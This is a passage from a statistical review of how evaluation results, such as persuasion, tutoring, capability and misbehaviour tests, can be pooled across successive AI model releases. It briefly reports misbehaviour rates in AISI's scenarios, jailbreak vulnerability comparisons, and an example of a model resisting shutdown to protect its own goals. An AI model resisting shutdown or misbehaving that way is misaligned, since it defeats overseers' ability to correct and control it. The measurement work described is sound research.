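Hackenburg and colleagues also found a reason not to extend the line to larger models. They scored whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Larger models did this more reliably, and once the regression included that score, the slope shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. The two most advanced models in the study, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, already had perfect scores. If larger models were more persuasive mainly because they completed the task, further increases in size would do little to make short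 messages more persuasive. This analysis was not part of the original plan, but its prediction is more plausible than persuasiveness rising indefinitely with model size.

In the follow-up, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations instead of single messages. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 17 base models and 707 political issues. Pooling data from such experiments calls for a separate intercept for each one (a study fixed effect), so that the slope comes from comparing models within an experiment.

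Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same post-training, which makes those models much easier to compare. They also included models with whatever post-training their developers had chosen.

| Models | Gain in persuasion per tenfold compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

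The interval for the developers' models is more than three times as wide as the one for the uniformly trained models, even with thousands of participants. More participants wouldn't narrow it much, because the developers' models differ in too many ways besides compute. For example, two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, had about the same estimated compute, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in compute would add, according to the overall slope.

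A regression on compute would leave this gap unexplained, and a regression on release date would attribute it to seven months of progress. The cause was apparently a change in post-training, which neither variable measures.

Researchers can't redo a company's pre-training, but they can change an open model's post-training and nothing else. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply to the participant. This raised the persuasive effect of open Llama models by 2.3 points on average, and brought an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.6 points for the developers' models. The cause of the gain within each model is clear, but the size of the gain still depends on the model's starting point.

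The two papers also show how easily slopes on different scales can mislead. The 2025 paper suggests that conversation may benefit more from scale than single messages do, but its 1.59 points are for a tenfold increase, while the 1.26 points for single messages are for multiplying parameters by 2.7. For a tenfold increase, the single-message figure becomes 2.9 points, which suggests the opposite. The evidence for either conclusion is weak, since the country, the issues and the measure of scale also changed between the papers.

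### Running the same tasks on successive releases

When the outcome depends only on the model, researchers can give the same tasks to successive releases without human participants. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six models used the same harness, with large token budgets and repeated submissions.

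Some scores depended heavily on the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the budget from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, but only 12 problems were used, so this is little more than one extra problem solved. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, the typical budget was already 16 million tokens, and raising it to 30 million added 0.3 points.

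Even when models share a harness, the measured gain between generations can depend on the token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. Suppose an old model scores 30% at a small budget and 32% at a large one, while its successor scores 40% and 60%. The gain is 10 points at the small budget and 28 at the large one, and both comparisons are fair. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations over a wide range of matched budgets and reporting the whole curve of scores against budget. A meta-analyst could then read off results from several studies at the same budget.

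In the task-level analysis, which also included a set of hacking challenges, newer models solved more of the tasks in every benchmark, but not always with fewer tokens. Some settings had to differ even with a common protocol. The highest reasoning setting used was "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and these labels may not correspond to the same effort.

Successive model releases don't always improve. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to fill in another as that person. They then checked whether answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way as among real people. They tested three Llama releases, all with 70 billion parameters, on the same 14 pairs of questionnaires.

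| Release | Correlation with human results | Relations with the correct sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 13 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.70 | 13 of 14 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.65 | 10 of 14 | 0.40 |

Because the releases are the same size, any difference must come from something else that changed, such as the training data or the post-training. But 14 pairs are too few to establish that the newest release is worse. Even if it got three signs wrong that its predecessor got right, and none the other way round, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. Lee and Wang call the ranking only indicative. They advise checking each new release rather than assuming it is better, and this advice doesn't depend on the ranking.

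*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* covers much more of the release history, with 68 models from March 2023 to July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. A fixed language-processing model then measured how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were. For the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

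The slopes were negative in all 1,000 rounds of resampling by family, so the decline didn't depend on one particular choice of models. But every round reused the same prompts and the same single answer from each model to each prompt, so the resampling doesn't show how much the slope would change with new prompts or new answers. The regression's 273 pairs of models for the everyday objects aren't independent observations, because each model appears in several pairs. The most influential points come from the earliest periods, which had the fewest models. The periods also differ in length, so the slope isn't a rate per year.

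### Cost, retired models and the newest arm

Running old and new models on the same prompts is cheap when a program can score the answers. Trials with people cost much more, mostly because of the participants. In Merali's translation trial, the models' answers to nearly 1,400 tasks cost less than a dollar in total. Adding a model without adding participants therefore costs almost nothing, and by the formula above it makes the slope more precise. But the estimate for each model becomes less precise. Dividing 500 people among 25 models leaves 20 for the newest, which is far too few for a school that only wants to know about that model.

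Trials also can't include closed models that developers have retired, so the available range of release dates is often short. Open models last longer because researchers can keep copies, but the persuasion results suggest that a slope among uniformly trained open models may not apply to the commercial products most people use.

The newest model in a trial is soon outdated. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025, when GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were among the most advanced models available. Neither their experiments nor Merali's include GPT-6 Astra. If the ministry's trial takes eight months from first lesson to published report, and a new tutor appears every four months, the newest tutor tested will be two generations old at publication. If each generation adds 0.10 to the effect, the effect measured for that tutor would be 0.20 lower than the current tutor's.

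The ministry could keep the trial open and add an arm for each new release. It shouldn't compare pupils in a new arm with pupils who took part a year earlier, because pupils' experience with AI and the lessons around it may have changed. Each new round needs its own control group and at least one of the older tutors.

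## Which statistical models can link results from different generations?

After several rounds of its trial, the ministry must decide how much an old tutor's results count as evidence about the newest one. Random-effects pooling ignores how old each result is, and a regression on release date assumes that all the tutors' effects lie near one line. Other statistical models assume that related AI models resemble each other, that effects shift unpredictably from one release to the next, that differences between AI models carry over from one study to another, or that one underlying ability explains the results of many tests.

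### Partial pooling within families and developers

Snapshots from the same family usually share training methods and much of their data, so their results tend to be similar. Partial pooling uses this similarity. It estimates each model's effect from its own data and, to a degree the data decide, from data on related models. With snapshots nested in families and families nested in developers, the equation is

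$$y_i = \mu + D_{d} + F_{f} + S_i + e_i$$

where $D_d$, $F_f$ and $S_i$ are the deviations of the developer, the family and the snapshot, and $e_i$ is sampling error. Each deviation has a mean of zero and a variance of its own ($\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$).

Nesting snapshots within model families changes the value towards which an estimate shrinks. Suppose the effect averages 0.30 across all models (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.60 within a new snapshot's family (standard deviation 0.10). If a small study of that snapshot finds an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.15, shrinkage towards the overall average lowers the estimate to 0.43, while shrinkage towards the family average raises it to 0.57.

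Nesting also changes how much evidence a collection of models contains. If $J$ models are spread evenly over $K$ families, and we leave developers aside, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{J}$$

before sampling error. With 20 models, four families and both variances at 0.02, this is 0.006. Twenty unrelated models with the same total variance would give 0.002, so the 20 related ones are worth only about seven independent observations. Testing 20 more models from the same four families lowers the variance to 0.0055, while testing five models from a fifth family lowers it to 0.0048.

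Some evidence suggests that the developer level matters too. Bosnjakovic ranked developers on 14 scales that each had an undesirable end, such as sycophancy. Agreement between the rankings was 0.527 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of scales, so a developer that does badly on one scale tends to do badly on others.

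Families can also differ in how fast they change. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an analysis of multilingual question answering, gives each family its own intercept and its own slope on model size, and partially pools both. An analyst could use release date in place of model size. A single slope for all models can hide large effects, as *DEPART* (2026) found with seven multilingual models. Splitting words into more pieces had opposite effects on different models, so the average slope was roughly zero.

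### HiBayES

AISI has released software for partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits success counts directly with Bayesian regression models, so a count of zero needs no correction. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. The raw average over all items is 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a population of domains, and estimates overall performance to be about midway between the two scores.

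In another example, models usually passed all their attempts at a task on an agentic benchmark or failed all of them, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Misbehaviour tests likewise need a separate rate for each scenario if a model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in others.

These examples nest items and benchmarks within models. Luettgau and colleagues mention families and developers as further sources of variation, but their analyses don't include those levels. Anyone who adds them should check the priors, because a handful of models provides too little data to outweigh a poor prior, unlike thousands of test items. In the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the prior for the standard deviation between models puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 in log odds, or about five percentage points near a rate of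 50%. Suppose a snapshot misbehaves in 25 of 50 runs. The snapshot's estimate moves 89% of the way to the group average if the standard deviation between models is 0.1, but only 7% of the way if it is 1.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the HiBayES package to compare four ways of estimating uncertainty. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results.

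*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies partial pooling while a test is still running and stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise enough. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, this saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The saved trials could be used to test more models. But the method pools items only within one combination of model and task, and requires them to be exchangeable there, so it doesn't link generations by itself.

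Partial pooling across generations assumes that the snapshots in a family are exchangeable, which can hide a dangerous exception. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage of misbehaviour in 60% of runs, while four other Anthropic models did so in 8% or less. If testers had run Mythos 5 only ten times and it had reached that stage in six, shrinkage towards the other four models would have lowered the estimate from 60% to about 45%. With hundreds of runs, the shrinkage would be negligible.

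Cross-validation, which checks how well a statistical model predicts data left out of the fit, can show whether partial pooling helps. Hong and colleagues used it to choose a partially pooled model over alternatives for their biology trial. They left out individual observations, which is suitable for predicting more results of the same kind. To test whether pooling helps with the next generation, an analyst should leave out the newest generation and predict it from the older ones.

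### Effects that drift

A random walk takes the order of the generations into account. Each generation's true effect equals the previous one plus a random step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \omega^2), \qquad y_t = \theta_t + e_t$$

An old result still counts as evidence about the current model, but it counts for less with every generation that passes.

Suppose an old study finds an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and a smaller study two generations later finds 0.45 with a standard error of 0.15. Ordinary common-effect pooling gives the studies weights of 400 and 44.4 and produces an average of 0.225, half the effect found in the newer model.

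Now let the effect drift with a standard deviation of 0.10 per generation. Two steps add 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the variance of the old result when we use it as evidence about the newer model. Its total variance is 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.0225, which is exactly the variance of the new study. Both results get the same weight:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.20 + 0.45}{2} = 0.325, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{2}} = 0.106$$

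The same calculation for the older model gives 0.214, because its own study is precise and the new study is only weak evidence about it. Each generation therefore has its own estimate. The answer for the newer model depends heavily on the size of the drift:

| Drift per generation (standard deviation) | Weight of the old study | Effect of the newer model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.225 | 0.047 |
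| 0.05 | 75% | 0.263 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.325 | 0.106 |
| 0.20 | 21% | 0.396 | 0.133 |
| 0.30 | 11% | 0.423 | 0.142 |

The two studies can't determine the drift by themselves. Their squared gap is 0.0625, and sampling error alone would produce 0.025 on average. The rest implies a drift of about 0.14 per generation, but with a single gap the 95% interval runs from 0 to more than 5. An experiment that tests several successive versions in one harness would give a better estimate. The analyst squares the differences between neighbouring generations, averages the squares and subtracts the part due to sampling error. Without such an experiment, the analyst has to choose the drift by judgement, and should publish a table like the one above so that readers can apply their own judgement.

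An estimate of drift from one model family may not apply to another. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests AI agents in automatically generated scenarios, found that updates were associated with lower rates of unsafe behaviour in some families, but the size of the reduction was inconsistent. For some outcomes, the changes between models are so large that old results are almost useless for predicting new ones. In AISI's scenarios, the typical change between successive Anthropic models from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 is about 3 in log odds, assuming 300 runs per model. With changes that large, a rate of 10% in one model is compatible with anything from 0.03% to 97% in the next.

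The random walk also has no preferred direction. The five tutors whose effects rose from 0.10 to 0.50 imply a drift of about 0.07 per generation. With that drift, the model estimates an effect of 0.46 for the fifth tutor and predicts the same for the sixth, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.63. If the analyst adds an average step $\beta$ to the equation and estimates it from the same five results, the forecast rises to 0.60. That is close to the regression line, but later effects can move away from the line without having to return to it. Normally distributed steps also make sudden jumps very unlikely, so a change in safety training may call for a distribution with heavier tails.

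A change of harness can be mistaken for drift. If each study's results also shift by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate happens to stay at 0.325, but its standard error rises to 0.127. To separate harness effects from drift, researchers need to test different generations in one harness, or one generation in different harnesses.

### Network meta-analysis and bridging models

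Network meta-analysis compares models that nobody has tested together. In study $i$, which compares models $j$ and $k$, the difference between their results is

$$y_{ijk} = (\theta_j - \theta_k) + u_{ijk} + e_{ijk}$$

where $u_{ijk}$ is variation between studies. Suppose the ministry's first round compares tutors 1 and 3 and its second compares tutors 3 and 5. Tutor 3 is a bridging model, because it was in both rounds. If the later tutor leads by 0.20 each time, with a standard error of 0.07, tutor 5 should lead tutor 1 by 0.40:

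$$d_{51} = d_{53} + d_{31}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.07^2} = 0.10$$

Each additional link adds variance, so comparisons across a long chain of generations are imprecise. A control group without AI can also link two rounds, but unlike a fixed model snapshot, it can change between them. The people in it may become less typical, as happened in METR's trials with software developers.

Adding the differences is valid only if they are consistent, meaning that tutor 5's lead over tutor 1 in a direct comparison would equal the sum of the two leads, apart from chance. This assumption fails if a harness helps some models more than others, but not if it raises all models' results by the same amount, because that shift cancels within each study.

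The number of jailbreak attempts has this effect. For example, three models might comply with 5%, 2% and 1% of independent attempts, with all requests equally difficult. One study compares the first two models with one attempt per request, which gives a log odds ratio of 0.95. Another compares the last two with 100 attempts per request, which gives 1.33. An indirect comparison of the first and third models adds these to get 2.28. A direct comparison would give 1.65 with one attempt and 4.57 with 100, so the indirect estimate is wrong for both.

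Changing the test scenarios can distort comparisons even more. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used the same judge to score two model families on sets of Norwegian and English scenarios. Qwen models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on the English sets, while Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian ones. The choice of scenarios could therefore change the difference between a Qwen and a Gemma model by 30 to 67 points. The paper says that its results don't support claims about which family is safer.

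If a third study compares tutors 1 and 5 directly, the analyst can check whether its result agrees with the indirect estimate, which isn't possible with a simple chain of studies. Using several bridging models also helps, because the analyst can see whether a change of harness shifts all models equally. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell, while that of GPT-5 rose. If someone converted the horizon of a model that METR tested only on the old tasks, using GPT-5 as the only bridge would give a figure 2.4 or 3.6 times as high as using a GPT-4 version, depending on which version they used.

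### One scale for models and tests

Common-scale methods estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The approach resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who took different exams, but it uses whole benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions.

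Here too, bridging models keep results on a common scale. Suppose a model with a known capability of 2 scores 27% on a new benchmark, and its successor scores 73%. With a slope of 1, the benchmark's difficulty is 3 and the successor's capability is 4. With a slope of 2, the difficulty is 2.5 and the successor's capability is 3. One bridging model can't determine the slope, so researchers need to test at least two with different capabilities on both the old and the new benchmarks.

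Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and when the researchers dropped random benchmarks 100 times, the slope mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the slope doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks, but differences between harnesses could still affect it, because many of the outside scores came from different setups.

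The research organisation Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this method called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, the current version is a Bayesian model that includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the published intervals describe other models' positions relative to these two.

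Raw gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a rise from 140 to 150 on the index increases the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Neither version assumes anything about release dates, so an old model's results don't pull a new model's estimate towards them. Studying change over time requires a second analysis of the estimated capabilities, and that analysis can mislead. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

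The units are also partly a matter of convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the index, as they do for IQ. Ho and colleagues' own results support this. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864). The two curves space out very strong and very weak models differently, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either spacing.

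Two scales are comparable only if enough models and tests connect them. Anthropic uses an internal version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, the internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the links between internal and external data are sparse.

### Is there a single scale for misbehaviour?

Even capability doesn't fit perfectly on one scale. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four kinds of skill, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A single scale is still useful because it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well.

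For misbehaviour, an analyst would replace capability with a general tendency to misbehave, and difficulty with how strongly a scenario discourages misbehaviour. If all the slopes are positive, the equation implies that the models rank in the same order in every scenario. But GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's scenarios and less often in OpenAI's test. Even if the harness explains part of this reversal, an analyst who put both results on one scale would have to treat a large, systematic difference as noise.

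Jailbreak results conflict in the same way, even when they come from one harness. He and colleagues found that gpt-oss was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to repeated sampling but far less vulnerable to one of the model-driven attacks.

Bosnjakovic's rankings are the best evidence for a shared trait, but an average correlation of 0.49 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the scales measured answers to short passages rather than actions. Combining more indicators doesn't solve the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) converted public data on ten models' capability, safety and transparency to common scales, but warns that this doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent.

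The same action can also have different causes. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a personal post by a researcher at AISI, gives the example of a model that might resist being shut down either to protect its own goals or because it thinks the operator would be worse off. These two tendencies would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so the post calls for explicit models of how AI systems make decisions, judged by how well they predict behaviour in new environments. A single misbehaviour scale should pass the same test before anyone uses it to link generations. Until one does, separate scales for narrow behaviours, such as exceeding permissions on programming tasks, are safer.

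An analyst can combine several of these approaches, for instance by letting effects drift within each family and using bridging models to link the harnesses. But each addition requires estimating more quantities, and most collections of studies are small.

| Approach | Data needed | Assumption about change | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | Several models in each of several families | Related models vary around a shared average, in no particular order | An estimate for each model, family and developer | Pulls an unusual new model towards its relatives |
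| Drifting effects | Dated results and an estimate of the drift | Each effect equals the last one plus a random step | A current estimate and a forecast | Depends on the drift figure and handles jumps badly |
| Network meta-analysis | Studies that share bridging models | None over time, but differences between models must be the same in every study | Differences between models that nobody tested together | Harnesses that favour some models |
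| Common scale | Many models with scores on overlapping tests | None over time, but one trait must explain all the scores | The ability of each model and the difficulty of each test | Outcomes that depend on several traits |

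## How can a pooled estimate be kept up to date?

An analyst can pool only the studies that exist, whichever statistical model they choose, and many of those studies tested an AI model that was already well behind the best one available.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind. Following a preregistered plan, they searched a bibliographic database for papers on large language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to extract the details. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified as evaluations of named models. For each paper, they calculated

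$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available at the time of the test}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model in the paper})$$

where ECI is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points in the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also grew by 4.07 points per year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

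The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the test took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, it was 3.52. Medical researchers state the date far more often than researchers who test programming (28% against 5%), so these papers aren't typical and we can't treat 3.52 as the corrected figure for all papers. But the gap was positive in every field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

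*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured how old the newest model in each of 40 studies was at publication. The studies appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor. Only seven studies gave an identifier precise enough to determine the model version, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer model.

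These figures describe 40 studies that Iacono picked for variety rather than at random. He coded them alone and produced the paper in two days with a great deal of help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The difference between journals and preprints is plausible, but preprints aren't always current either. The newest models tested in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

### A meta-analysis with six versions

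Researchers update a living meta-analysis regularly as new studies appear. LLAMA LIMA, the synthesis of mathematics lessons with generative AI, is an example. Strohmaier and colleagues search for new studies every two months and publish a new version the month after. They accept experiments that measure mathematics performance and have a control group that did not use generative AI. Both peer-reviewed work and preprints under review qualify.

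The meta-analysis uses a Bayesian model that nests effect sizes within studies, since one study may report several. In its sixth version, based on a search on 1 October 2026, true effects vary around the average gain of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.42 between studies and 0.39 within them. Combining this variation with the uncertainty in the average gives a range of roughly −0.6 to 1.7 for a new effect.

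The living format makes it easier to correct mistakes. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a widely cited meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning that other researchers challenged within six days but that the journal took almost a year to retract. The sixth version of LLAMA LIMA dropped one study because its control group had been miscoded, and another because it used a different team's data without acknowledgement. With these removals and five new studies, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.52. A change between versions can therefore come from corrections rather than from a change in the technology.

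The rule about control groups may exclude more studies as AI becomes an ordinary part of schoolwork. Pupils who don't use AI may also become as atypical as the software developers who still agreed to work without it.

### The error from repeated looks

Testing a pooled estimate again after each update raises the chance of a false positive, that is, of declaring an effect that doesn't exist. If the true effect is zero, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If an analyst repeats the test each time an equal amount of data arrives, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive will eventually occur.

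Clinical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, the result must be at least 4.56 standard errors from zero at the first look, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. A living meta-analysis can use this approach, but somebody has to decide beforehand how much evidence will be enough. LLAMA LIMA has no fixed end date, so its total number of looks is unknown.

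Bayesian methods can also protect against false positives from repeated analyses. A moderator's Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the moderator has an effect, divided by their probability if it has none. If the moderator has no effect, the chance that its Bayes factor ever reaches 30 is at most one in 30, however often the analyst checks. This holds only if the analyst fixes the hypotheses and priors in advance.

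Repeated looks are hardly a concern for LLAMA LIMA's main result, because the average is about five standard errors from zero. They are a greater concern for the moderators. Three moderators have Bayes factors of 30 or more, but two of them, the number of hours and the grouping of pupils, entered the analysis only in the sixth version, in which Strohmaier and colleagues also changed the priors for categorical moderators. The Bayes factor for grouping ranges from 3 to 84 depending on the prior, so the next few versions will be a better test of this finding than the current one.

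These corrections all limit false claims about an effect that stays fixed. If the effect changes over time, an estimate with every correction applied can still describe last year's models rather than current ones.

### Fast updates of old evidence

Updating a pooled estimate more often shortens only the time between a study's appearance and its inclusion in the estimate. With a search every two months and publication of the update a month later, that time is about two months. In Iacono's sample, the newest model in a study was already about nine months old when the study appeared. Instant updates would therefore reduce the total delay from about eleven months to about nine.

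LLAMA LIMA's list of studies gives each one's publication date and the year of the technology it tested. Here is the count for all 37:

| Published | Studies | Technology from the same year | One year older | Two or more years older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2026 | 15 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Only one of the 15 studies published in 2026 tested technology from 2026. The three newest, from August and September, tested technology from 2024 or 2025. Some of these technology years may be too recent, because Strohmaier and colleagues used the year of the lessons when a study didn't identify the model.

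The updated analysis found a higher pooled average than the first version, from January 2026, but doesn't attribute the rise to better AI. The Bayes factor for the year of the technology is 1.7, which is almost no evidence either way. Only one study is from 2026, so searching more often would hardly help.

### Automated synthesis

Software could at least reduce the work. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that a systematic review often takes more than a thousand hours. Their system of AI agents takes a research question, searches for studies, extracts the results and calculates a random-effects average. They tested it on whether language models are more persuasive than people, and compared the result with the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues.

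The system found five of the seven studies in the human analysis and added three others. One had appeared after the human search ended, another was a preprint from a site that the human reviewers hadn't searched, and the third was irrelevant. Its average was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. Hölbling and colleagues had found 0.02, with an interval that included zero.

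Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the difference is within 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is too generous here, because any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would have passed, including ones that show a clear advantage for humans or for AI. The human analysis gives no evidence of a difference, but the automated one would lead a reader to conclude that models are more persuasive (p < 0.001).

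The system was also imprecise in extracting individual results. For the seven effect sizes that appeared in both analyses, its values had a correlation of 0.69 with those in the human analysis. The averages may differ partly because the question given to the system also allowed comparisons with non-model messages that didn't have to come from a human persuader. Two of the system's developers had co-written the human analysis, so the comparison between the two analyses wasn't fully independent.

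Human reviewers could still use such a system to find candidate studies quickly, if they check which studies it includes and the numbers it extracts. In a living meta-analysis, an unnoticed extraction error would carry over into every later version.

### Trials that expect the technology to change

Because the main delay arises before publication, study design matters more than the speed of synthesis. Medical researchers faced this problem with surgical devices that manufacturers kept improving. Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues proposed tracker trials in *Trials and fast changing technologies* (2000). In these trials, researchers start randomising early, without a fixed sample size, and add new versions as they appear. They analyse the accumulating results at intervals and can drop versions that do badly.

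The education ministry's trial would become a tracker trial if it added every new tutor on release. The difficulty is the number of pupils. With 600 pupils a year and a new tutor every four months, each round has 200 pupils. If the ministry divides them equally among the new tutor, the previous one and no tutor, there are about 67 in each group. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

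$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{67}} = 0.17$$

standard deviations, so the trial couldn't detect an improvement of 0.10 from one tutor to the next. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 800 pupils per group. A tracker trial of realistic size is better at estimating a trend over many releases than at ranking two neighbouring ones.

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) suggests that trials of health apps and websites test the principle behind the treatment and let the software improve within limits set in advance. A conventional trial freezes the software so that every participant gets the same treatment, but the software may be obsolete by the time the results appear. For an AI tutor, the principle might be to give a hint before an answer. The ministry could randomly assign pupils to a tutor with or without this rule, and let the underlying model change for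 both groups at the same time.

A finding about a principle can still hold after a model is replaced, but only if the benefit doesn't depend on the model's abilities. If hints add 0.20 with both the first version and a second that is much better overall, pooling across versions is reasonable. If they add 0.20 with the first version and nothing with the second, the average of 0.10 describes neither. This could happen if the first version often gave wrong answers and hints led pupils to question them. Researchers should therefore record which version each pupil used and report the contrast for every version.

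One possible principle of this kind, from LLAMA LIMA, is that AI helps more when it supplements a teacher (an estimated gain of 0.68) than when it replaces one (0.09). But this compares studies with different pupils and lessons, and AI replaced a teacher in only four of them. A trial could test the principle by randomly assigning classes to the two arrangements.

### Re-running part of a study on each successor

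Tests without human participants are cheaper to repeat, and repeating a small part of one may be enough. Iacono suggests choosing a subset of cases in advance, such as difficult items and important failures, and running them on a new model when the conclusion is likely to change. The trigger could be the release of a major successor, the retirement of the tested model, a change in its tools or a fixed date. The original results stay unchanged, and the new ones appear as a dated supplement. Nobody has yet shown that such subsets reliably predict the result of a full rerun, and Iacono lists this as an open question.

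A subset rich in difficult cases needs weighting. Suppose a test of misbehaviour has 900 easy scenarios and 100 hard ones, and the old model misbehaves in 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Its overall rate is 6.8%. Researchers run the successor on 50 of each kind, and it misbehaves in one easy scenario and ten hard ones. The raw rate of 11 in 100 looks worse than the old model's. If we restore the original mix, the successor's rate is

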